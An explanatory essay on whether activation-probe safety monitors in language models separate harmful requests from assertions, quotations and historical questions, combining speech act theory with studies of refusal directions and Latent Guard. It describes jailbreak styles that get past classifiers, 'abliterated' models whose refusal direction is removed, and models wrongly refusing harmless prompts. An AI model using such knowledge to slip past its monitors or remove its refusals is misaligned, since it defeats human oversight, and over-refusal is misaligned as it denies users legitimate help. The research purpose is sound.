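# Whether language models' safety representations distinguish requesting, asserting, quoting and discussing harmful content

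## The question, and how a probe reads harm from a model's activations

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, but this training fails often enough that researchers have looked for a second check, such as a probe monitor. While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict some property of the prompt, in this case whether it is harmful. A probe monitor flags any prompt that scores above a set threshold. It takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway, and it can finish before the reply begins.

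Harmful words, though, reach a model for many reasons. Take forged passports, in four prompts:

- "Tell me how to forge a passport." (a request for help)
- "Anyone with a decent printer can forge a passport." (an assertion)
- "Does this message break our forum's rules? 'Tell me how to forge a passport.'" (a quotation to classify)
- "How did resistance groups in occupied Europe come by forged passports?" (a historian's question)

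Only the person making the request wants help with a crime. The assertion contains no request. The moderator quotes the request word for word but wants a verdict on it, and the historian wants an account of the past. Philosophers of language describe such differences with terms like force and the use-mention distinction. A human reader can easily tell the four apart. Does anything inside the model differ between them in a way that a monitor can use? If not, the monitor's operator must either block the moderator and the historian along with the forger, or raise the threshold until all of them get through.

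### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 64 in Qwen 2.5 32B, from Alibaba. Each layer adds something to the list. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), reworks each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result as a running sum:

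$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list and $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. An activation is this list at one token and one layer. It typically holds a few thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property may vary.

Which token a probe reads matters a good deal. In these models, a token takes in information only from itself and the tokens before it. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, this means no activation can represent the whole request until the last token of the user's message, called the instruction token. A few formatting tokens follow it, and the model picks the first word of its reply at the last of these, the template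 token.

The same rule applies to quotation. The activations at the pasted words can reflect the moderator's question about the forum's rules only if the question comes before the pasted message. If it comes afterwards, only the activations at later tokens can reflect that the moderator was quoting.

### The simplest probe

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, builds about the plainest probe there is. Run 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through the model and keep one activation for each. Average the harmful activations, average the harmless ones, subtract, and scale the difference to length one:

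$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

A new prompt $x$ with activation $z(x)$ then gets the score $s(x) = v \cdot z(x)$, the projection of its activation onto the difference $v$. The monitor flags the prompt if this score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Researchers call this the difference-of-means method.

Schwarz uses a further 100 prompts of each kind to pick the layer that separates them best and to set $\tau$ at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, so that the monitor should catch about 95% of harmful prompts. Harmless scores play no part in setting $\tau$, so this method does not control the false-alarm rate. To get one activation per prompt, Schwarz takes the largest value that each coordinate reaches at any token. A spike produced by a quoted phrase therefore stays in the result regardless of how the rest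 of the prompt uses the phrase.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose three harmful prompts have activations (4, 6), (5, 4) and (6, 5), and three harmless ones have (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). Harmful prompts score 7 on average and harmless ones 2, and a threshold halfway between is 4.5. Now four new prompts arrive:

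| Prompt | Activation | Score | Flagged at 4.5? | Flagged at 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request for a forgery | (6, 4) | 6.8 | yes | yes |
| Roundabout request for a forgery | (5, 2) | 4.6 | yes | no |
| Historian's question | (4, 3) | 4.8 | yes | no |
| Request for a soup recipe | (2, 2) | 2.8 | no | no |

The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate (also called the false-positive or false-block rate) is the share of harmless prompts it flags. At a threshold of 4.5, the monitor detects both requests for a forgery but also flags half the harmless prompts. At 5, it raises no false alarms but detects only one of the forgery requests. No threshold separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because the historian's prompt scores higher than the roundabout forger's.

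AUROC, the usual summary metric, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Difference-of-means probes are convenient, but they can miss more harmful prompts than a tuned probe when few false alarms are allowed. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted difference-of-means probes to twelve small models and got an average AUROC of 0.975. A second method, which tunes the direction to rank prompts well, got 0.982. When only 1% false alarms were allowed, the first method detected 71% of harmful prompts and the second 80%. A deployed safety classifier in the same comparison had an AUROC of 0.94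 but detected only 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

There is also no single "harm direction" for the method to find. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the same subtraction to similar data, 128 harmful and 128 ordinary instructions. But they read the formatting tokens after the request and kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal, which they call the refusal direction. When Llorente-Saguer compared a direction built this way with one taken from the largest values across the prompt, the two were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, close to a right angle. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

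### Information that is present but idle

A high score shows that the activations contain something that goes along with harm. It doesn't show that the model does anything with it.

The classic demonstration that probes can recover information a network's task doesn't require comes from outside safety research. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell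 to 60–63%. A harm probe could owe part of its success to the same source, because the vector for a word like "forge" carries the word's associations into $h_0$, before any layer has computed who wants what.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks with random weights and found that, at widths of about 100 units or more, a probe recovered the hidden variables as well as it did from trained networks. They studied vision models, and harm is a messier property than position in a picture, but the same caution applies to probes for harm.

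To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to interfere. One test that Barez and colleagues describe removes the probe's direction $w$ from an activation $h$ and lets the model carry on:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example above, this removal changes the historian's activation from (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), which the probe scores as zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the removed component affected it. If the behaviour stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another test copies the component from one prompt's activation into another's and checks whether the output changes to match.

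*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that were trained further on harmless data, some of which became more likely to answer harmful requests. A probe fitted before that training kept all of its separation between harmful and harmless prompts at the request. At the template's last token, it kept only 38% of that separation in the models whose refusals had weakened. So these models answered harmful requests even though information about the harm was still present at the end of the request.

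We also need to say what a probe is trained to detect. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to detect harmful replies. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model declined. The request probe gave a score of 0.998 and the reply probe gave 0.069. Both were correct, since the request was harmful and the refusal was not.

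A monitor that screens prompts may work well enough with information that the model encodes but doesn't use. Barez and colleagues consider early detection a proper use of probes, and screening doesn't require explaining the model. But the probe must track harm itself, not something that merely accompanied harm in the prompts used to train it.

### What the standard prompt sets teach a probe

Three prompt sets recur in this literature. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests phrased as direct instructions. Alpaca contains about 52,000 ordinary instructions. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts.

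Many probes, including Schwarz's and Llorente-Saguer's, are trained to tell AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones. The two sets differ in much more than harm, including topic, vocabulary and form. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting the refusal mechanism from tampering, calls Alpaca "topically distant" and notes that its harmful and harmless prompts are not matched pairs. A typical Alpaca prompt is a request for three health benefits of yoga. Even the punctuation differs. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly don't, so a classifier given only the final character would separate the sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer strips the punctuation for this reason.

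Subtracting averages cannot separate the effects of topic, wording, form and the act of requesting. If each of them shifts the activations, the difference of means is the sum of those shifts. In the two-dimensional example, the classes were 5 points apart. Suppose topic and wording accounted for 3 of those points and the request itself for 2. A harmless prompt with the same topic and wording would then score 5 on average, so the monitor, with its threshold of 4.5, would flag it. The training data would not have revealed this problem, because it contained no harmless prompts about forgery.

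Schwarz's five probes reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 at telling unseen AdvBench requests from XSTest's harmless prompts. Two text-only baselines, which use word or character counts and no activations, reached 0.976 and 0.987 after training on the same 200 prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made a similar comparison across many pairings of harmful and harmless sets. Their probes were over 98% accurate, and a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes did slightly better in both studies, but one would expect a near-perfect score on these sets whether a probe reads harm or vocabulary.

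Controlling for single differences between prompts helps a little. In the fine-tuning study, pairing harmful and harmless prompts of equal length barely changed the results, so length is unlikely to explain them, but this control doesn't rule out topic.

XSTest seems a partial remedy, since its harmless prompts use the vocabulary of harmful ones. Results on such prompts vary widely. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. A false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of probe, threshold and prompt set. Röttger and colleagues also wrote every XSTest prompt as a question, whereas AdvBench's prompts are orders,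 so sentence type can still help a probe tell the two sets apart. XSTest's ten prompt types include definitions and historical events, which are close to the historian's question about passports, but none involves judging a quoted request.

Separating the act from its topic and form requires pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and have a similar form but differ in what they ask. Averaging the differences in activations over such pairs largely cancels the effects of topic and form, leaving something closer to the difference between asking for a forged passport and asking about one.

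## What speech act theory and the use–mention distinction require

Building such pairs requires describing what a speaker does with a sentence separately from what the sentence is about. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic account in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). People use sentences to promise, warn, order and appoint as well as to describe, and philosophers after Austin call these actions speech acts.

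### Force and content

Suppose your manager tells you, "You'll be more punctual in the future." That could be a prediction, an order or a threat. The words mean the same in each case, but their force differs. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, which also gives a test for distinguishing force from effect. You can urge someone to leave by saying "I hereby urge you to leave", but you can't persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". Urging is an act with a certain force, while persuasion is an effect that may or may not follow. According to *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024), philosophers have widely accepted this distinction between act and effect, but have been less happy with Austin's further distinction between merely saying something and asserting it.

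An utterance's force can change while its content stays the same. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share one content, the door being shut, which the speaker asks about, orders or asserts, respectively. Austin's student John Searle writes the general form of a speech act as $F(p)$, where $F$ is the force and $p$ the content.

Peter Geach's paper "Assertion" (1965) argues that force is no part of a sentence's meaning. Someone who says "If he forged the passport, he'll be arrested" doesn't assert that he forged it. If the speaker then adds "He forged the passport", it follows that he'll be arrested. The inference works only if "he forged the passport" means the same thing in both places, even though the speaker asserts it only in the second. So a representation could capture a clause's meaning perfectly and still leave out whether anyone is asserting it.

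Grammar helps identify a speech act, but it isn't enough. If you overhear "shut the door", it may be an order or the end of "I intend to shut the door".

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1964 that an utterance's wording can determine its force, since "I promise to read that novel" already means that the speaker promises. But a person talking in their sleep can say those words without promising anything. Donald Davidson objected more generally that if a language had a sign for genuine assertion, actors and jokers would use it to make their performances more convincing. R. M. Hare replied that a society could adopt a convention under which saying a certain phrase counts as performing the act, even on stage. Mitchell Green answers Hare persuasively that asserting requires an intention, which no convention can supply.

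If Davidson and Green are right, no phrase in a prompt can prove what the user is doing, because anyone can write "This is only for research", whether or not it is true.

### Searle's five classes

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts speech acts by their point, the state of mind they express and their direction of fit, meaning whether the words are supposed to match the world or get the world to match them. Searle illustrates direction of fit with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. If both lists have bacon but the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word, but the shopper can't, because his purchases are supposed to match his list.

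| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | commit the speaker to something's being so | words to world | belief | "Anyone with a decent printer can forge a passport." |
| Directives | try to get the hearer to do something | world to words | desire | "Tell me how to forge a passport." |
| Commissives | commit the speaker to doing something | world to words | intention | "I'll have your passport ready by Friday." |
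| Expressives | express a feeling about something | none | varies | "Sorry about your passport." |
| Declarations | make something so by saying it | both | none | "Your passport is hereby revoked." |

Questions count as directives in this scheme because the speaker is trying to get the hearer to answer. So the forger, the moderator and the historian all issue directives, and only the remark about printers belongs to another class. Most of what people type into chatbots is also directive. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, coded 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. About 98% were directives, and the rest were mostly greetings, thanks and similar remarks. People planning a crime may be less willing to share their chats, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to make fewer requests.

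Nearly everything users send a language model is a request, so a probe that perfectly distinguished requests from other speech acts would flag nearly every message and be almost useless as a monitor. A monitor needs to identify what the user is requesting.

Searle also thinks "force" is a misleading metaphor, because it suggests a single scale. He lists twelve ways speech acts differ. For example, a suggestion and an insistence have the same point at different strengths, while a general's order differs from a private's request in the speaker's authority. A linear probe gives each prompt one score along one direction. It might separate requests from assertions well, but if Searle is right, no single direction could capture force as a whole.

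### Requests that look like something else

"Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about the listener's ability, but people use it to ask for the salt. "You're standing on my foot" is a statement that normally serves as a demand to move. These are indirect speech acts, in which the speaker performs one act by performing another.

To make a request, a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise it as one and must give the hearer some way of doing so. Someone who remarks on the weather while privately hoping for the salt has therefore requested nothing. It is less clear whether someone who asks if you intend to quit smoking is suggesting that you quit or only revealing a hope that you will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the second reading. Rod Bertolet doubts that there are any indirect speech acts at all. On his view, "Can you pass the salt?" is only a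 question, which happens to reveal a wish. Anyone who labels prompts for a safety dataset faces this dispute, because "I've always wondered how people forge passports" could be a request for instructions or could only reveal a wish to know.

A model computes its activations from the text, so two users who type the same words in the same conversation produce the same activations even if their intentions differ. No labelling can help a probe distinguish the users in that case. If a forger copies the historian's question hoping to learn a useful trick, he performs the same speech act as the historian for a different purpose. A probe that scores the two prompts alike has therefore classified the act correctly.

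Indirect and incomplete requests seem to be getting more common. Šekrst and Karlić found a shift of 14.9 percentage points between their 2023 and 2025 samples, from prompts that name the desired action to prompts that leave it unstated. Some users paste in song lyrics with no instruction, and the grammatical mood of such a prompt is a poor guide to what the user wants.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested how well models infer the act behind a question by keeping its wording fixed and changing the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game, and a confession when a panicked student says it to her classmates. Models had to choose among five interpretations. On 400 deliberately hard items, the best of twelve models scored 0.67 and people averaged 0.88. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may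 well have narrowed. Models also sometimes read malice into a kind question, such as an older sibling's offer to carry the shopping. A probe that accurately detected the model's interpretation would then raise a false alarm.

### Using words and mentioning them

A speaker uses the name "Jim" in "Jim went to Paris" to talk about a man, but mentions it in "'Jim' has three letters" to talk about the name itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) starts from this contrast and says that nobody has made it precise without controversy.

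Reports of what other people said come in several forms:

- Direct: The customer wrote, "Tell me how to forge a passport."
- Indirect: The customer asked how to forge a passport.
- Mixed: The customer wanted a passport "good enough for Calais".

A direct report quotes the customer's words. An indirect report gives their content in the reporter's own words, without quotation marks, and in this example it drops the customer's imperative "Tell me". As Davidson noticed, the reporter in the mixed report uses the words "good enough for Calais" to say what the customer wanted and also attributes those words to the customer.

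Quotation marks are an unreliable sign that words are being quoted or mentioned rather than used. A speaker who says "My name is Donald" mentions the name without pronouncing any quotation marks, and writers often use italics or indentation instead. Quotation marks also appear where nobody is quoting anything, as on the packet in a shoebox that reads "Do not 'eat'!" A user who pastes in a threatening email and asks whether it is a crime may well leave them out.

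Philosophers disagree about how far quotation separates words from the sentence around them. W. V. Quine described a view on which a whole quotation is a single word. On that view, the name inside "'Cicero' has six letters" is no more a meaningful part of the sentence than the verb "let" inside "letters". The usual objections are that readers understand quotations they have never seen before, and that words separated from the sentence in this way couldn't be both mentioned and used in it, as they are in a mixed quotation. On Donald Davidson's theory, quotation marks point to the displayed words, which may also be used in the sentence.

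A language model starts out much closer to Davidson's picture, because a quoted "forge" gets much the same initial vector as an unquoted one. Whether the model distinguishes quotation from use therefore depends on whether later processing adds that the words belong to somebody else.

Models' answers suggest that they can distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used G. E. Moore's puzzle that it is absurd to assert "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", even though both halves could be true. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models whether such sentences made sense. Saying that the speaker was reading aloud raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't.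 It raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, so the worksheet story alone can't explain the effect.

The models may already have learned the puzzle, though. Some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and the models' judgements about what a speaker would say didn't match those about what a listener should infer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of reasoning about the speaker.

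### Acts inside acts

Consider the prompt "Translate into Spanish: 'Pay by Friday or I'll burn your shop down.'" It contains two speech acts with different speakers:

$$\text{Request}_{\text{user}}\big(\text{the model translates “}\text{Threat}_{\text{writer}}(\text{the shop burns})\text{”}\big)$$

When a user asks a model to translate a message threatening a shopkeeper, the user makes the request, but someone else made the threat. The user may be the shopkeeper, a lawyer or a police officer. A good translation has to preserve the threat, so we should expect a good model to represent it. The difficulty for the monitor is tracking who made the threat. If the activations carry only "threat" and "request", without tying each act to its speaker, the monitor may flag the victim.

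If the user adds "so that I can post it through his door", the quotation and the request for a translation stay the same, but the user now plans to make the threat.

In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), Searle argued that a novelist pretends to assert things, without meaning to deceive anyone. Shared conventions suspend the usual commitment to the truth of what one says. On his account, whether a text is fiction depends on the author's intentions, not on any property of the text. When a user asks for a crime story, the request is real, the narrator's assertions are pretended, and a character may make threats that are real only within the story. Searle also allowed that a novel can contain genuine assertions, and a working method for altering a passport works just as well when a character explains it.

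### Two kinds of harm

Whether quoting words makes them harmless depends on how they do harm. A threat does harm largely through its force, which quotation removes, so a clerk who reads a threatening letter aloud in court threatens nobody. Much the same is true of a slur used as an insult.

Quoting a password still discloses it. If I tell you that a note on the desk reads "The password is ZETA-42", you have the password. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general reason, which is that a quotation contains the word it quotes, whereas a word such as "lobsters" does not contain the things it refers to. A quotation of a recipe therefore contains the recipe, and a detailed enough indirect report also passes it on, whether each step is phrased as an order, a statement or a question. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, concludes that the fact that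 a request is about language does not by itself authorise a model to reproduce a protected string.

Slurs show that the two kinds of harm can be hard to separate. If a slur's offensiveness is part of its meaning, as Christopher Hom argues, quoting it should not offend, because a quotation refers to the word itself and does not use its ordinary meaning. Yet many people object to hearing certain slurs even in quotation. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs are prohibited words and offend because saying them breaks the prohibition, which can cover mention as well as use. The dispute is unresolved, which gives monitor designers a reason not to treat quotation as a general excuse, even for insults.

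*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies Austin's terms to what models write. It treats stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups as speech acts, and the entrenchment of harmful hierarchies as their effect. It also extends this scheme to all harms from language systems. The scheme fits demeaning remarks well because their harm depends on the act performed, but it fits dangerous instructions less well because a reader can follow the steps whatever act the writer performed.

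### What each kind of signal predicts

These distinctions give a grid of acts and contents. Suppose there are three probes, each detecting just one thing. A topic probe scores high on any text about forging passports. A mood probe scores high when the prompt's main clause is imperative. An act probe scores high when the user asks for help with a forgery, however they phrase it. The last two columns list the probes that would score high on each prompt and on its counterpart about renewing a passport.

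| What the user does | Example about forging | High for forging | High for renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders help | "Tell me how to forge a passport." | topic, mood, act | mood |
| Requests help with a question | "Could you walk me through forging a passport?" | topic, act | none |
| Requests help with a statement | "I need to forge a passport and could use instructions." | topic, act | none |
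| Makes an assertion | "Anyone with a decent printer can forge a passport." | topic | none |
| Asks for a verdict on a quotation | "Does this break our rules? 'Tell me how to forge a passport.'" | topic | none |
| Orders a translation of a quotation | "Translate into French: 'Tell me how to forge a passport.'" | topic, mood | mood |
| Asks about history | "How did resistance groups come by forged passports?" | topic | none |
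| Orders a summary of history | "Summarise how resistance groups came by forged passports." | topic, mood | mood |
| Orders a story | "Write a scene in which a smuggler buys a forged passport." | topic, mood | mood |

Training on AdvBench and Alpaca roughly amounts to comparing the two cells in the top row, which the topic probe and the act probe both separate. Comparing AdvBench with XSTest is more like comparing the top row with the historian's question, which differs from it in both mood and act. One can isolate the act by comparing the order for help with the order for a historical summary, or the indirect question with the historian's question. It also helps to check that a direct order and an indirect request get similar scores.

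The rows with quotations would help identify another kind of probe, which detects a request for a forgery but not who is making it. This probe would score high for the moderator and the translator, although neither wants a forged passport.

Even a probe that always identified the speech act correctly would miss some harm. If the quoted message in the translation row were a forger's manual, the user would still be asking only for a translation, but the reply would contain working instructions. In such cases, a monitor has to check what the reply would contain as well as what the user is trying to do. The moderator's question is safer in this respect, because a verdict on the manual needn't repeat any of it.

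None of these recent applications of speech act theory tests activations. Šekrst and Karlić classify prompts, Corvi and colleagues classify outputs, and the other three score models' answers. Reynolds's benchmark, which comes closest to the grid, has 18 items in nine pairs and uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous content. One pair contrasts an order to output the word "BLUE" with a request to classify that order when it appears in quotation marks.

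Reynolds acknowledges, though, that every pair also changes the kind of reply the model should give. Adapting such pairs for probes brings the same problem, since changing what the user asks for nearly always changes the right reply. A probe that separates the two prompts at the template token, just before the model answers, may be detecting either the user's speech act or the reply the model is preparing.

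## First view: models judge harmfulness separately from deciding to refuse

A monitor could avoid this problem by reading an earlier token. Several research groups think that a model judges whether a request is harmful by the end of the user's message and decides to refuse only afterwards, at the template tokens. If they are right, the monitor could read the judgement before it mixes with the plan for a reply. It could then treat the historian's question as harmless even when the model wrongly refuses to answer, and flag a forger's request even when its wording gets the model to help.

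### A single direction for refusal

Before 2025, researchers often treated harmfulness and refusal as one thing inside a model, largely because of work by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Volunteers have since used the method to remove the refusal direction from models' weights, and have published the results as "abliterated" models.

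The refusal direction also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because a well-behaved model refuses harmful instructions and answers harmless ones, the direction could reflect either the model's judgment of harm or its decision to refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differ, so a single direction does not fully describe refusal, but those for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to the rest. Pushing activations along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

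### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, began by observing that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions when they deleted the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, even though the request was unchanged. The model has already processed the whole request by the last instruction token, so something relevant to refusal must happen between that token and the template token.

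If a model refuses everything harmful and answers everything harmless, an activation that tracks harm also tracks refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed the model's mistakes to tell the two apart. They sorted instructions into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They used the two groups that the model handled correctly as reference clusters, and checked at each layer which cluster each mishandled instruction was closer to.

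| Group | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | refused harmful (by construction) | refused harmful (by construction) |
| Harmless, accepted | accepted harmless (by construction) | accepted harmless (by construction) |
| Harmful, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

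At the instruction token, the mistakes group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses it. At the template token, they group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction. The instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model they tested.

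The bottom row matters most for false alarms. When models refuse a harmless prompt, it is usually because the prompt sounds dangerous. If the activations at the instruction token reflected only alarming words, these prompts should have been grouped with the harmful ones, but they weren't.

Other work supports this interpretation of the template token. Li and colleagues trained a probe at that token to predict whether the model's reply would be safe. Among harmful requests alone, the probe separated those that Llama 3.1 8B would answer safely from those it wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.973. Since all of these requests were harmful, the probe must have relied on something besides harm.

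Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. Activations at the template token may also group by harmfulness, and the model may have misclassified the prompts it got wrong. If it classified a harmful request as harmless, it would accept the request, and the activation would fall among those for harmless requests. This explanation is a little strained, because the same model's activation for the request was in the correct group a few tokens earlier. But the classification could have changed in between, and grouping alone can't rule that out.

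### The reply inversion task

For their interventions, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference of means at the instruction token and took a refusal direction from the template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless instruction made the model refuse it. This complicates the view, because the harmfulness direction might just be a second way of triggering refusal.

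The reply inversion task avoids this problem by changing what the words of a refusal mean. The prompt first reports an instruction, such as "User wants to make a cake." It then asks whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement that the request is harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", a word that normally signals agreement, while a tendency to refuse, without that judgement, should produce "No". The experimenters steer the activations along one direction or the other and check the answer.

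| Reported instruction | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only triggered refusal should have kept it at "No". Adding the refusal direction left the cake answer unchanged and turned the correct answer about the bomb into "No", as if it produced that word regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues call this causal evidence because directly changing the activations changed the answers.

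A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out to Zhao and colleagues that "No" is an answer to the question in this experiment, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer. The researchers agreed that "refusal rate" here means the rate of "No", and suggested that the refusal direction may carry a tendency to produce refusing words more than a decision to decline. They said that without the two prescribed answers, steering along this direction makes the model sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The objection mostly casts doubt on the name "refusal direction", since steering along the harmfulness direction still reversed the model's verdict about a cake.

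### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor on the harmfulness signal and called it Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues set out its scoring rule in full:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the instruction token after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the average harmful and harmless activations at that layer. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At each layer, the rule measures how much more similar the prompt's activation is to the harmful average than to the harmless one. It then averages these differences across layers and flags the prompt if the result is zero or more.

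Suppose there were only two layers to average. At one, the prompt has a similarity of 0.62 to the harmful average and 0.55 to the harmless one, a difference of +0.07. At the other, the similarities are 0.40 and 0.45, a difference of −0.05. The mean difference is +0.01, so Latent Guard flags the prompt. The sum also includes $\ell = 0$, the starting list, which depends only on the last word or punctuation mark of the message.

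The averages come from 200 prompts per model. Of these, 100 are harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar set, JailbreakBench, that the model refused, and 100 are harmless requests from Alpaca and XSTest that it answered. Harm and refusal therefore coincide perfectly in the training data, and Latent Guard relies on the choice of token to separate them.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The test prompts included jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get past refusal training. Some added strings of odd characters to the request, some wrapped it in persuasive arguments, and some placed it in a ready-made template. Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. The widest reported gap was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard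 3 17.8%.

Every persuasion prompt was harmful, so those figures are detection rates, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues say Latent Guard was also particularly good on the harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, which makes its detection rates more informative. However, the comparison used each monitor's own threshold. When Mishra and colleagues re-tested Latent Guard on reworded prompts in 2026, it ranked prompts by harmfulness less accurately than a text-only baseline.

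Latent Guard is also useful when someone with access to a model's weights retrains it to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that this retraining barely changed the harmfulness signal. A monitor that depended on the model's refusals would fail once the model stopped refusing.

### Harm signals without refusal

If harmfulness is separate from refusal, it should be detectable in models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer tested this on abliterated models, using directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The directions' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those for the ordinary chat versions. Removing the refusal direction from the harm direction left at least 89% of the harm direction's length and hardly affected detection.

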